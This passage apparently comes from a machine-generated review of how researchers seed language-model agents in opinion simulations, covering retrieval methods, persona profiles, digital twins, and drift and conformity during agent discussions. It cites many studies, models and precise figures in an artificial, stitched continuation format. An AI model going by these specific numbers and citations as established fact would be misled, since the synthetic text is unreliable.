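where q is the query and dⱼ is any passage already picked. A passage scores well if it is relevant but unlike those already in the set, and λ sets the balance between the two. If the first passage Dana's program picks is about the senator, a second post about politicians would lose points and a post about the closed clinic might take its place.

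MMR makes the content more varied, which may help vary the framing, but it can miss differences in stance. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2026) points out that when two opposing posts have similar vectors, MMR penalises the second for resembling the first. In Chen and Choi's tests, MMR improved coverage of perspectives in only four of eight combinations of search method and corpus, and by less than a tenth in each.

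Searching with several queries worked somewhat better. Chen and Choi had GPT-4 write out different perspectives on a question, searched for each one, and took the top results from each search in turn. Coverage rose in six of the eight combinations. On the large web collection, the share of questions that one widely used search method covered fully rose from 30.6% to 33.7%. However, GPT-4 chooses which views to search for, and language models cover common human arguments much better than rare ones, so the search may miss the unusual posts that a corpus could have contributed.

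Another approach is to label each post's opinion before retrieval. Agrawal and colleagues had a model label posts with their subject, sentiment and strength of feeling, then stored these labels with the text. They tested this on a forum for online sellers and on reviews of three hotels, retrieving 20 passages at a time. With the labels, the mix of sentiments in the retrieved passages was 18% to 48% closer to the mix in the whole collection, measured by Wasserstein distance. Sentiment isn't the same as stance, and the gain may be smaller on other subjects, because the researchers chose ones on which opinions were divided. If the collection leans one way, passages that match it more closely will lean that way too.

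Yang, Dong and colleagues set a quota of two documents for, two against and one neutral. A small classifier labelled the stance of the top 20 documents, and the program filled the quota from these, searching further down the ranking if one kind was missing. The table gives Claude Opus 4.8's average stance when added documents made up 18.9% of those from ProCon.

| How the program chose five documents | Added documents argue for | Added documents argue against |
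|---|---|---|
| Top five | +0.37 | −0.33 |
| Five at random from the top 20 | +0.33 | −0.23 |
| MMR | +0.20 | −0.15 |
| Quota | +0.15 | +0.04 |

MMR let slightly fewer of the added documents through than the quota did, but the shift was larger when those documents argued against. When they argued for, the difference in shift was small enough to be chance. Choosing documents with varied content is therefore different from balancing their stances. Combining the quota with an instruction to weigh both sides brought the average to within 0.03 of neutral in both cases, while the instruction alone helped much less. In a test with no added documents, the quota and the instruction together also raised a model's rating of how many arguments the answers covered from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5.

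These methods suit a chatbot that should give each user a balanced answer, but they could make a simulated public more uniform. If every agent in the worked example gets two documents for, two against and one neutral, every file has an average stance of 0. The total variance is then 0.02, the same as if all agents had identical text, even if no document appears twice. Each agent would see more arguments, so the variety of framings could rise while the spread of stances fell.

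A simulation therefore needs its quota across the group, not within each agent's file. If 60% of a public supports a policy, the researcher could give 60% of the agents text that mostly supports it and 40% text that mostly opposes it. A search bias that is usually a fault could help find such text. When Chen and Choi searched Wikipedia with a statement of one side, every method they tested returned more passages from that side. Searching for "abortion should be broadly protected" for one agent and "abortion should be more restricted" for another would tend to give each agent more text from its own side. But the researcher would then have decided the agents' positions in advance, so only the agents' reasons, and not the spread of their stances, would be evidence about the corpus.

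### Whether retrieval adds variety in practice

The largest relevant test, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), measures what models state as fact. It covered 155 topics and 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT families, released between late 2022 and August 2025. Thirty topics were general, such as nuclear weapons, same-sex marriage and free speech. The other 125 were people and events linked to 12 countries, such as the Tigray War and K-pop. Every model received the same 200 requests on each topic, such as one for an essay, for 1.7 million responses in all.

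Another model split these responses into 70 million claims. A program then grouped claims that implied each other, so different wordings of one claim counted once. The measure of variety is the exponential of the entropy, as in the Vendi score, but calculated from each group's share of the claims. Ecologists use the same measure to estimate the effective number of species. A score of 940 means the responses are as varied as 940 equally common claims. Larger samples turn up more rare claims, so Wright, Masud and colleagues reduced the samples to a similar level of completeness before comparing them.

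Each model answered once from its own knowledge and once with paragraphs from the top 20 Google results for the topic. For comparison, the researchers also measured the claims in the top 40 web pages.

| Source of the claims | Effective number of claims, estimated average |
|---|---|
| Models without retrieval | 940 |
| Models with retrieval | 1,596 |
| Web pages | 3,111 |

Retrieval increased the variety of claims by about 70%, but the models still produced much less variety than the web pages contained. Even GPT-5, the highest-scoring model, averaged 2,621, which was below the web pages' score. The true gap is probably larger, because the web sample was less complete than the models' samples.

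The variety of claims generally increased from one model generation to the next in every family except Qwen. Gemma 3 and GPT-5 showed the largest gains, though newer models have come out since. Within a generation, larger models tended to produce less varied claims than smaller ones. The researchers suspect that larger models memorise more and so return to the same facts, but they didn't test this.

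Topics from most countries had similar scores without retrieval. Adding retrieval increased variety most for general topics and for those linked to the United States, India, Russia, France and China. The gain was larger where the search results themselves were more varied, with a correlation of 0.73 across the 12 countries and the general topics. This is what we would expect if diverse text widens the models' output. The researchers ran their searches from the United States, which may explain why the results for some countries' topics were less varied.

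Without retrieval, the models' claims also reflected English-language knowledge more often than local knowledge. For eight countries, Wright, Masud and colleagues matched the claims to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five countries and the local articles significantly more for none. The researchers asked their questions in English, so the result may differ in other languages.

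The measure covers factual claims, not stances, which limits what it can show about controversial topics. A model that lists 50 different benefits of nuclear power makes 50 claims for the same side. Retrieval could therefore raise the effective number of claims without changing any agent's stance. The higher score is better evidence that agents give more reasons than that they disagree more.

The setup also resembled individual seeding more than shared seeding. The program matched paragraphs to each of the 200 requests separately and shuffled the order of the more relevant paragraphs, so different responses could draw on different text. There is no reason to expect the same gain from a simulation that runs one search and gives every agent the results. The advantage of retrieval also disappeared when the researchers scored the same responses by the average cosine similarity of their embeddings.

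### Dividing a corpus between models

Researchers can also seed agents by training several models on different parts of a corpus. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether this division helps when models learn from text that models wrote. They randomly divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text between 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After training, each copy generated new text. The researchers pooled and shuffled this text, divided it equally between the copies, and trained them again, for ten rounds in total.

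The researchers measured perplexity on held-out human-written text, where a lower score means better prediction. A single model trained on everything did best at first, since each copy in a larger group had less to learn from, but the single model's predictions then worsened quickly. Averaged over all ten rounds, four copies did best with both of the smallest models, OPT-125M and GPT-2. With a larger version of OPT, the best number of copies rose to 16. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with human text in each round reduced the differences but didn't change the overall pattern much.

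Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so we can't tell from these results whether the copies held different opinions. Large differences in stance are unlikely because the corpus was divided at random. Each copy received hundreds of passages or more from the same source, so the average position would be nearly the same in every share. For the same reason, 16 random documents hardly separate the agents in the worked example. To give models different stances, a researcher would have to divide the corpus by viewpoint, as *CommunityLM* did with tweets from Democratic and Republican communities.

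## Agents built from individual people's posts, interviews and survey answers

Building each agent from a different person is the most promising way to get varied answers from a corpus, because one person's posts cancel each other out less than random documents do. Researchers can also compare each agent's answers with those of the person it represents.

### Posts from X users during the 2024 election

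*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,186 people who had posted on X about the 2024 US presidential election. Each agent replied to the posts its user had replied to, in at most 100 characters. The agents ran on a smaller and a larger model from each of three families: Google's Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two versions of Mistral, and DeepSeek V2 and V3.

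One prompt gave the agent only a number for the user's political leaning, from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and explained the scale. The other gave it the user's name, bio and 30 of their posts, but not the leaning. A classifier scored each message as pro-Democratic (−1), neutral (0) or pro-Republican (+1). A user's leaning was the average score of 50 of their earlier posts, and users between −0.25 and +0.25 counted as neutral.

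Given only a user's political leaning as a number, most models wrote replies from across the political spectrum, whatever the number was. When DeepSeek played Republican users, adding their posts raised the share of pro-Republican replies from about 45% to 95%. But when it played neutral users, adding their posts cut its share of neutral replies from 71% to 13%. Some of these users may have posted in support of both parties, which also gives an average leaning near 0, so a partisan reply isn't always out of character.

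To compare agents with people, Nudo and colleagues calculated an ideological consistency score. If C is the user's leaning, rounded to −1, 0 or +1, and s is the score of a reply, the consistency of that reply is

1 − |C − s| / 2.

A Republican user whose replies are half pro-Republican and half neutral averages 0.75, so an agent representing that user should also score 0.75, not 1. With posts in the prompt, agents playing Democrats and Republicans generally scored higher than the people they represented, especially on the larger Mistral and DeepSeek models. Agents running on the larger Gemini model came closest to their users' scores.

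Adding the posts also made the agents' replies more toxic. Perspective API, an automated classifier, scored about 5% of the human replies above 0.6 for toxicity. Agents given only the user's leaning wrote few toxic replies, while agents given posts wrote more, and Google's models exceeded the human rate. The researchers also ranked each reply's toxicity against the 30 posts in the prompt. An agent that matched its user's usual tone would average around the 50th percentile. Most models were above that, and many replies from Google's models were at the 100th percentile, meaning they were at least as toxic as every post in the prompt.

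Partisan symbols increased too. People used hashtags in about 4% of their posts and emojis in about 13%, while Mistral used them in more than 49% of its replies. #MAGA and a few similar hashtags appeared up to 10 to 15 times as often in DeepSeek's replies as in human ones. The agents' vocabulary, however, became more like that of real users when they had posts. Even so, small samples of the agents' replies tended to contain more varied words than human samples of the same size, while large samples were more repetitive, so reading a few replies is a poor way to judge the variety of a simulated population.

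### Wider groups with less variety inside each camp

The users' posts restored the direction of political differences but exaggerated their size. A simplified calculation of the effect on stance spread assumes that half the agents play Republicans and half play Democrats, that DeepSeek's percentages for Republicans apply to both parties, and that all remaining replies are neutral.

| What the agent receives | Replies on the user's side | Variance within each party | Variance between parties | Total variance |
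|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning only | 45% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Posts and bio | 95% | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The total variance doubles, but the variance within each party falls by about four fifths. A researcher who measures only the total would conclude that the posts made the agents more diverse, even though answers within each party became more alike. The within-party variance also combines differences between agents with changes in a single agent's answers from reply to reply, so it can't show how much agents in the same party differ from one another.

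The effect may be smaller in other settings. The 30 posts all came from a collection about the election, so any information about a user's life outside politics had to come from the bio. A 100-character limit also leaves little room for mixed feelings and makes slogans more likely. Nudo and colleagues suggest that models learn in training to give extra weight to slogans and party labels, because these predict the surrounding text well, but didn't test this.

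### The weight of a few partisan sentences

In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) removed parts of agents' profiles to find out which parts cause the exaggeration. They built the profiles from answers to the 2020 American National Election Studies survey. A program turned each answer into a sentence, such as "You are a strong Democrat." It described a rating of 90 or more out of 100 for a politician or group as love, and a rating of 10 or less as hate.

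The researchers shortened the profiles in steps, removing first the love and hate sentences, then the person's party, and finally their 2020 vote. Even the shortest profile kept the person's ideology, the national problems they considered most important, their demographics and their hobbies. Each agent answered a questionnaire before interacting with other agents. The main results come from GPT-4o mini, and three other models gave similar results.

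On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between ratings of one's own party and the other party was 15 points larger among agents with full profiles than among the survey respondents. Removing the love and hate sentences reduced the gap to the human level, and removing more made it smaller still. But removing those sentences had no effect on how agents judged their opponents' character. They still described their own side as honest and generous and the other side as selfish and mean until the researchers also removed the party sentence.

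The agents then joined a simulated version of Twitter, with 500 agents and 5,000 steps in most runs. At each step, an agent read ten posts and could repost one, share a news headline or do nothing. If it reposted something, it saw the author's short public biography and decided whether to follow the author. The researchers measured segregation with the E-I index,

EI = (E − I) / (E + I),

where E is the number of ties between parties and I the number within them. The index is −1 when no ties cross party lines and 0 when half of them do.

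With full profiles, hardly any ties crossed party lines. Removing the love and hate sentences made little difference, but also removing the party sentence made the network much more integrated. The share of cross-party ties came close to the 21.5% (an index of −0.57) that an earlier study had found among American legislators on Twitter. When Michailidis and colleagues removed the same sentences only from the public biographies, the network barely changed. The segregation therefore came mainly from each agent's own prompt rather than from what the agents could see about one another.

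Michailidis and colleagues propose salience as an explanation. Survey respondents are asked for a position on every question, even on subjects they rarely think about. A program then turns the answers into sentences, all of which appear in every prompt, and the model treats each one as an instruction. As a result, an agent based on someone who rarely thinks about party politics considers it whenever it shares a headline or follows a stranger.

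The same account would explain the results for X users, whose prompts contained little except politics. It also suggests that retrieval can make an agent a caricature of a balanced person. A search for the posts closest to a question about abortion leaves out Dana's remarks about diesel and bake sales, and the posts it returns make abortion look like Dana's main interest.

The experiment doesn't yet establish the salience account, because deleting a sentence removes information as well as emphasis. A better test would keep the party sentence and add how much the person cares about it. The wording of the profiles may also have caused the 15 points. The program turned ratings of 90 and 100 into the same word, "love", so the model's guesses may have been too high.

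The researchers also tried to dilute the politics by telling half the agents that they loved soccer and half that they hated it, but this didn't change political polarisation either. As they removed political sentences, the divide between soccer lovers and haters grew, which fits the salience explanation, but it soon levelled off and never came close to the political divide. If salience is the cause, political sentences must count for much more than others, so adding the bake sale back to Dana's prompt may not help much.

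Deleting sentences from the profiles until one figure matches the human data doesn't make the simulation realistic. The profiles that reproduced the human ratings of the parties still produced an almost completely segregated network. With all three kinds of sentence removed, 46.0% of Democratic agents and 22.4% of Republican agents said they would follow someone from the other party. In a study of the 2012 election, 33% of liberal Twitter users followed conservatives and 20% of conservatives followed liberals. Those users all followed politicians, so they aren't a good benchmark for ordinary voters.

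### Two-hour interviews

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that interviews may cause less exaggeration than surveys, because people in interviews talk about what matters to them. The largest test used Park and colleagues' two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. An early version of these agents, which ran on GPT-4o, became known for its accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The agents matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*.

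Agents can score high on accuracy even if their answers differ little from one another. If every agent gave the most common answer to each question, the agents would match 59.3% of people's answers. The participants matched 79.5% of their own answers when asked again, so identical agents would score 75% on the same measure, which divides the first figure by the second.

The current version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, measures variety directly. It compares agents given only demographic details with agents given a person's interview transcript and survey answers, except the answer to the question being asked.

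| | Demographics only | Interview and survey | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of answers, relative to participants | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average strength of the correlation between two answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average strength of the correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Share of variance along one main dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% |

The agents with demographic details had about half the participants' variance in stance (the square of the standard deviation), and those with the longer text had about three quarters. The longer text therefore restored roughly half of the missing variance.

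The other rows show how stereotyped the individual agents were. When attitudes are closely tied to ideology, an agent's political label predicts most of its answers. Real people combine views in less orderly ways, like the Catholic in Dana's file who would never have an abortion but doesn't want senators to decide for others. The interviews and survey answers removed about 60% of the excess in all three measures. Like the posts from X, they widened the group's range of views, but they made individual agents less stereotyped, whereas the posts made them more so.

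Park and colleagues also tested whether the agents' answers were closer to those of the person they represented or to the model's default, meaning the answers of an agent with no information about the person. Agents given demographic details matched the default 75% of the time and the person 61% of the time. Agents given the interview and survey answers were closer to the person, matching them 73% of the time and the default 64% of the time.

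Agents given only the interview lost little accuracy when the transcript was cut or summarized. They were 69.4% accurate with the full transcript, 67.1% with a random 80% of it removed, and 68.7% with bullet-point summaries in place of people's own words. A summary may be enough to predict multiple-choice answers, but it could remove the personal details that make one agent's reasons differ from another's, and the survey didn't measure reasons.

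An interview contained the answer to about one question in ten and evidence for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For the rest, the model had to rely on demographics and its priors.

The gain in variety also depends on the model. With only demographic details, GPT-4o already gave answers nearly as spread out as people's, so the interviews could add little variety. The text also didn't help in games with real money, such as dividing a sum with a stranger. The agents' choices correlated with people's at 0.45 to 0.50 with interviews or survey answers, compared with 0.56 with only demographics. After designing the study and collecting the data, three of the researchers founded a company that develops simulations of this kind.

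### Digital twins and unfamiliar questions

The results were much weaker in the largest test on new topics. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins, agents that each imitate one real person. Each prompt contained around 128,000 characters of the person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and demographics. The researchers then invited the same people to 19 new studies and gave the twins the same tasks. The studies had 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a certain article or apply for a certain job.

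The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant on 140. The average correlation between a twin's answer and that of the person it represented was 0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variance in people's answers. Twins given only 14 demographic details reached 0.145. An agent with no personal information still reached 0.08, because different people saw different versions of some questions.

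The distances between answers show where the twins ended up. On a scale where the full range of answers is 1, the average distance from a full twin's answer was

- 0.132 to the answer of a twin with only demographic details,
- 0.175 to the answer of an agent with no personal information,
- 0.252 to the person's own answer.

Hundreds of answers about a person had moved the twin only a little way from where demographics alone would have put it.

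Personal text can still make a group of agents more realistic without bringing each agent's answers closer to those of the person it represents. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Agents given only demographics might both answer 3, while agents also given personal text might answer 3 and 5. Each agent is one point off in both cases, but the agents with personal text preserve the order of the two people's answers and the two-point gap between them.

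The questions probably explain much of the difference from the interview study. Park and colleagues tested agents on one General Social Survey question while giving them the person's answers to others from the same survey. Peng and colleagues' twins were asked about subjects their prompts might not mention. Chuang and colleagues found the same pattern on a smaller scale, where a stated belief helped agents answer related questions but not unrelated ones. Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0.

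The correlations were lower for political outcomes than for others. The twins also tended to give correct answers to factual questions, so their answers lacked the variation that arises among people because some are better informed. A simulated debate about vaccines or crime rates could therefore leave out disagreements that come from mistaken beliefs, unless the seed text states those beliefs outright.

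### More detail or more people

Interviews and questionnaires add detail to each profile. Researchers can instead spend the same effort on creating more profiles. Yao compared the two approaches on 100 open questions that real users had asked a chatbot, on subjects such as religion, gender politics and AI ethics. Seven models answered as the same 20 invented people at each level of detail.

On most models, the one-line occupation produced most of the gain in variety, and further detail added little. Adding education, income, marital status, religion and politics to the basic demographics raised the average distance between opinions by only 0.004. A full biography brought another modest increase on all seven models. In a small blind test, human judges rated the occupation-only answers broader in 38.1% of comparisons and the basic-demographics answers broader in 28.6%, a difference that could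 be due to chance.

Adding more people brought in opinions that hadn't come up before. Yao split the 20 people at random into four groups of five, and 59% to 82% of the opinion categories in one group had no close match in another, depending on the comparison. Some of that is sampling noise, since about 30% of the categories also had no match between two random halves of the answers given without a persona. The average distance between opinions hardly rose when the number of people went from 5 to 20, so the new opinions didn't make the group more spread out overall.

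A researcher who wants many different reasons should therefore recruit more authors before collecting more text from each one. There are better grounds for collecting interviews when the goal is agents that represent individuals accurately. Yao's results also suggest job titles as a baseline for any corpus. A list of twenty job titles is free and works 2.5 times as well as the best of four other simple methods, which included raising the temperature and telling the model to consider diverse perspectives. If agents with individual seed text don't produce more varied opinions than agents with job titles, the corpus isn't adding much variety.

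The advantage of detailed profiles was smaller when the agents talked to each other. Agents with full biographies produced 46% more opinion categories than agents without personas when each answered alone, but only 15% more in a group discussion. The increase was 82% when each agent had a private interview with neutral follow-up questions. The discussions involved five personas and the other two settings involved 20, so group size may explain some of the difference. The average distance between opinions rose by 12% to 14% in all three settings, which means the discussions mainly reduced the number of different opinions.

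### When many profiles collapse into a few types

Adding profiles of people doesn't fix every lack of variety in models' answers. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,144 profiles by combining 26 attributes, from age and country to hobbies and medical history. Eight models, mostly small open ones, answered a 44-question personality test as each person. The comparison group was 2,058 real Americans from the same pool that Peng and colleagues used for their twins.

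The researchers treated each set of answers as a point in a space with 44 dimensions, one for each question. They drew a neighbourhood around each real person, sized by the distance to that person's nearest real neighbours. Coverage is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one agent. A second measure, local intrinsic dimension, estimates the number of independent ways in which similar respondents differ.

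The human answers had an average local dimension of 14.4, while seven of the eight models scored between 4.6 and 7.3. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage, with 80% of the human neighbourhoods, but only half the human dimension. The eighth model, MiniMax-M2-Her, looked more varied than people, with a dimension of 22.3, but most of its variety lay outside the range of human answers, and it covered only 6% of the human neighbourhoods. Increasing the number of profiles from 50 to 1,100 barely improved the results for any model.

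This is consistent with Yao's finding that adding more people increases coverage, because Yao counted opinions in free text, whereas Xiao and colleagues examined combinations of answers across a whole questionnaire. An agent with a new occupation can contribute a new opinion and still have the same general character as the agents already in the group.

Models that followed their profiles closely also exaggerated them. The profiles set each personality trait to low, neutral or high. Xiao and colleagues measured the gap between "high" and "low" agents with Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical standard deviation within the groups. Every model that ranked the agents accurately had an average d above 6, and Qwen3-32B reached 13.7.

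The researchers point out that psychologists already call a d of 2 "huge", but that benchmark is too strict here because it comes from comparisons of ordinary groups, while these agents were told to be high or low on the trait itself. Comparing the top and bottom thirds of real people on a normally distributed trait would give a d of about 4.1, and the models still went well beyond that. Scores on the test run from 1 to 5, so the averages of two groups can't be more than 4 points apart, and a d of 13.7 requires a standard deviation within each group of less than 0.3 points. Agents with the same label therefore had nearly identical scores, and the agents split into distant, uniform groups, as they did with the posts from X.

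Models also left out much of the detail they received. When agents introduced themselves in their own words, they mentioned their gender 89% of the time and their country 86%, but their age only 30% and their social class 23%. Adding class to every profile can therefore still produce a population in which most agents don't mention it.

How alike the agents' answers are depends on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B answered "3" to 83.7% of the personality questions but used the widest range of answers of any model on 131 moral dilemmas. Political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's answers to the dilemmas, so those answers didn't differ much by ideology.

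When Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the profiles of the 2,058 real Americans, its answers still formed separate clusters in a plot, while the people's own answers were spread across it. This suggests that the clusters don't arise only because random combinations of attributes can produce unusual people, for whom a model might resort to stereotypes. However, such plots can make clusters look sharper than they are. The study also included no leading commercial models, and the interview results for Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that a stronger model with richer text may do better.

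### How much of the variation comes from the model

In these experiments, all the agents in a group ran on the same model. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) instead mixed up to four models in one simulated social network. They chose from five open models of similar size and rotated which model played which persona, to separate the effects of model and persona. Each prompt contained a name, a bio and up to five earlier posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Posts by AI agents may differ less from one another than human posts do.

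The main outcome was how many comments an agent's posts attracted. In networks with two models, the choice of model explained 10.2% of the variance in comments per post and the persona explained 8.6%. With four models, the figures were 31.7% and 5.6%. The choice of model may have explained more in the four-model networks partly because they all included both gpt-oss-20b, whose posts usually attracted the most comments, and Magistral-Small, whose posts usually attracted the fewest. Many of the networks with fewer models lacked one or both.

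The agents' wording is more relevant to variety. A classifier picked the correct model out of five for 92% of texts, and the correct persona out of 43 for 33%, far above the 2.3% expected by chance. The posts in the prompt therefore affected how the agents wrote, but the model had a stronger effect. When Roytburg and Ippolito averaged the vocabulary of each combination of model and persona, the closest match in 92% of cases was the same model with a different persona.

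Their study didn't measure opinions, and two agents can use similar words to take opposite sides. Mixing models would probably make a simulated public sound more varied, but it may not add many arguments, since Kim and colleagues found that five leading models made largely the same ones. A researcher could test which differences come from the corpus by running the same personal files on several models and rotating them in the same way. If a file's differences in stance or reasons persisted across models, that would be evidence that the person's text produced them.

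## What discussion does to differences present at the start

Individual seed text can give agents different positions and reasons, but many simulations then let the agents talk for several rounds, which can undo part of what the text added. In Yao's experiment, discussion shrank the gain from full biographies. Agents can lose their differences by drifting back to the model prior as they answer repeatedly, and by imitating one another.

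### Drift and imitation

Drift and imitation can reduce stance spread by the same amount. Suppose half the agents start at +0.8 and half at −0.8, which gives a variance of 0.64, and the model prior is +0.5. If every agent drifts a fifth of the way towards the prior in each round, the gap between the camps shrinks to 0.8⁵, or 33%, of its original size after five rounds, and the variance falls to 0.07. The variance also falls to 0.07 if every agent instead imitates the group, moving a fifth of the way towards its average in each round. The two results differ only in the average, which moves from 0 to +0.34 under drift and stays at 0 under imitation.

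Researchers can reduce imitation by limiting whose messages each agent reads, but drift occurs even if an agent reads only its own earlier answers. Separating the two effects requires a second run in which the same agents answer the same number of times without reading each other's messages.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) includes such a comparison for factual questions. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 exam questions and disagreed on 1,048 of them. In one of several parallel conditions that followed, the agents only reconsidered their own answers, and they kept them in 3,277 of 5,200 cases. In the other 37%, a change of answer after reading the other agents' answers would be weak evidence of conformity, because the agent also changed its answer without reading them. Agents probably change their answers less often on questions where the copies agree from the start.

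### The same 25 agents, alone and in groups

Fadel and colleagues made a matched comparison on questions with no correct answer. Their 25 agents discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or whether politics should move to the left. All the agents in a run used the same small open model: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5 7B. Each agent had a role (such as nurse or retiree), a related concern and an assigned stance. Twelve agents were for, twelve against and one neutral. Thirteen were also told to show confirmation bias by giving more weight to information that supported their beliefs.

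The discussions lasted ten rounds. From the second round on, each agent read its own last reply and those of its neighbours, then wrote two or three sentences. In one network, every agent read all the others. In a second, small-world network, each agent read about six others, most of them nearby on a ring. The third network had two communities with few links between them. In the matched solo runs, the agents started from the same first-round replies but then read only their own. With three models, four topics and three random populations, there were 36 solo runs and, across the three networks, 108 group runs.

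| Condition | Stance variance, round 1 | Stance variance, round 10 | Average loss | Runs that ended less varied than the solo run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 0.573 | 0.324 | 44% | |
| Everyone connected | 0.573 | 0.075 | 86% | 34 of 36 |
| Two communities | 0.573 | 0.097 | 82% | 33 of 36 |
| Small world | 0.573 | 0.165 | 70% | 31 of 36 |

Groups ended with less variance than the same agents alone in 98 of 108 runs. Averaged over the three networks, variance fell by 0.46 in the groups and by 0.25 in the solo runs, so more than half of the groups' drop did not require discussion.

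Almost all of the solo loss happened between the first and second rounds, when the average variance fell from 0.573 to 0.315. After that it stayed between 0.31 and 0.33. Gradual drift would have continued for longer, so a change in the prompt may explain part of the drop. Only the first prompt contained an instruction for agents to match their wording to their assigned stance. For those with the strongest stances, the instruction was to "argue forcefully and make no concessions to the other side". Some agents may have become less emphatic without it. Fadel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they didn't compare the agents' final stances with the model's own position. Drift to the model prior may therefore account for only part of the 44% loss that occurred without discussion.

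Stances in the groups became more extreme on average, so compromise does not explain the additional loss of differences there. The assigned stances averaged 0, so agents that moved towards the average of their neighbours' views would have ended near neutral. Instead, the average distance from neutral rose from 0.70 to 0.78 in the groups, while it fell to 0.60 in the solo runs. In 53 group runs, every agent that still held a stance ended on the same side, and in 21 of these, all 25 agents ended at the same extreme.

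Drift and imitation together could produce this pattern. If drift gives one side a small majority, agents that follow the majority will turn that majority into near unanimity. The solo runs are consistent with the first step, since the average stance in a typical solo run ended 0.29 away from neutral. A direct test would check whether each group ends on the side its solo run leans towards.

The type of network mattered less than the presence of other agents. Only the fully connected and small-world networks differed clearly from each other. Agents in the fully connected network read four times as many replies, so the difference could be due to either the number of neighbours or the shape of the network.

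### Where drifting agents end up

Early evidence that agents return to a model's default position came from debates between simulated partisans. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had a model write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats. The main experiments used GPT-3.5, and the agents debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Some debates also included a default agent whose entire profile was "You are an American." At regular intervals, the agents privately rated how serious the problem under debate was, from 0 to 10.

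The default agent's ratings stayed nearly constant, and the partisans' ratings moved towards them. The partisans moved in the same direction when the default agent was absent. Two Republicans debating each other also became more moderate, although neither had started at that more moderate position, so simple imitation can't explain the change. People may become more polarised when they talk only to their own side. Taubenfeld and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment in England by Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley (2023), which found this effect among Labour and Conservative supporters.

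To test whether the model caused the shift, Taubenfeld and colleagues asked a Republican agent 100 political questions and trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 of its answers. They then repeated the debates with the original life stories. Agents of both parties expressed more Republican views, and training on a Democrat's answers had the opposite effect. The model's default therefore affects agents even when their profiles stay the same, though the training may also have changed how the model played a partisan from the first reply. The reported averages over 40 debates show where the agents moved but not how much their views still varied.

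Newer models show a similar but looser connection between the model's own leaning and the group's final answer. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5 opposing yes-or-no stances on moral and political issues. After three rounds, the majority's answer matched what the same model said when asked directly in 59% to 76% of cases. Two unrelated answers would match about half the time if "yes" and "no" were equally common, so the model's own leaning influenced the outcome but did not determine it.

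### Facts that disappear from the discussion

Discussion can also remove the details that make one agent's reasons different from another's. Wan and colleagues took issues from 710 moral disputes on Reddit and 1,044 news articles, divided the background of each issue into short factual statements, and gave each agent some of them. After each round, they recorded which facts still appeared in the agents' replies. A model labelled a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone understood or judged the issue, and human annotators agreed with about 77% of these labels.

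Before the discussion, the agents mentioned nearly all their facts. After three rounds, between 22% and 72% of the critical facts no longer appeared in any agent's reply, depending on the model, the kind of issue and the network. Interaction caused most of this loss. On the news issues, GPT-4.1 agents lost 19.2% of the critical facts over three rounds without contact, compared with 67.8% in a full discussion.

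The facts that survived were more general than those that disappeared. If Dana took part in such a discussion, the post about the closed clinic and the four-hour journey might turn into a remark about access to care, which any agent could have made without a corpus. Agents inevitably shorten a long exchange when they summarise it. But if later prompts contain only the latest replies, any detail missing from those replies is lost permanently, so preserving the corpus's contribution requires the program to keep including the seed text in the prompts.

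Agents also picked up claims that their model would have rejected. Wan and colleagues gave one GPT-4.1 agent an invented falsehood as its evidence and gave the others true facts about the same issue. The falsehood appeared in the conclusions of 37.4% of the other agents, even though GPT-4.1 recognised every such falsehood when it had the full article. The agents were imitating content, because drift would have taken them away from the claim.

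### Compared with people

People influence each other too, so a simulation should show some convergence. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected complete discussions from 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four, covering 107 contested statements. Participants rated a statement privately, chatted with each of the other three in turn, and rated it again. The researchers then simulated the same groups with agents that received each person's demographics, first rating, written justification and first public post. Even with this small-scale form of individual seeding, groups of agents whose models had no further training converged more strongly than the human groups.

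Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, found more conformity in individual agents as well. They simulated 341 participants in an earlier experiment on immigration and on oil and fuel, using 12 open models. Each agent rated a statement, saw the ratings and reasons that the real participant had seen, and could then change its answer. The measure of influence was the correlation between two differences:

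- the average rating of the others minus the agent's first rating,
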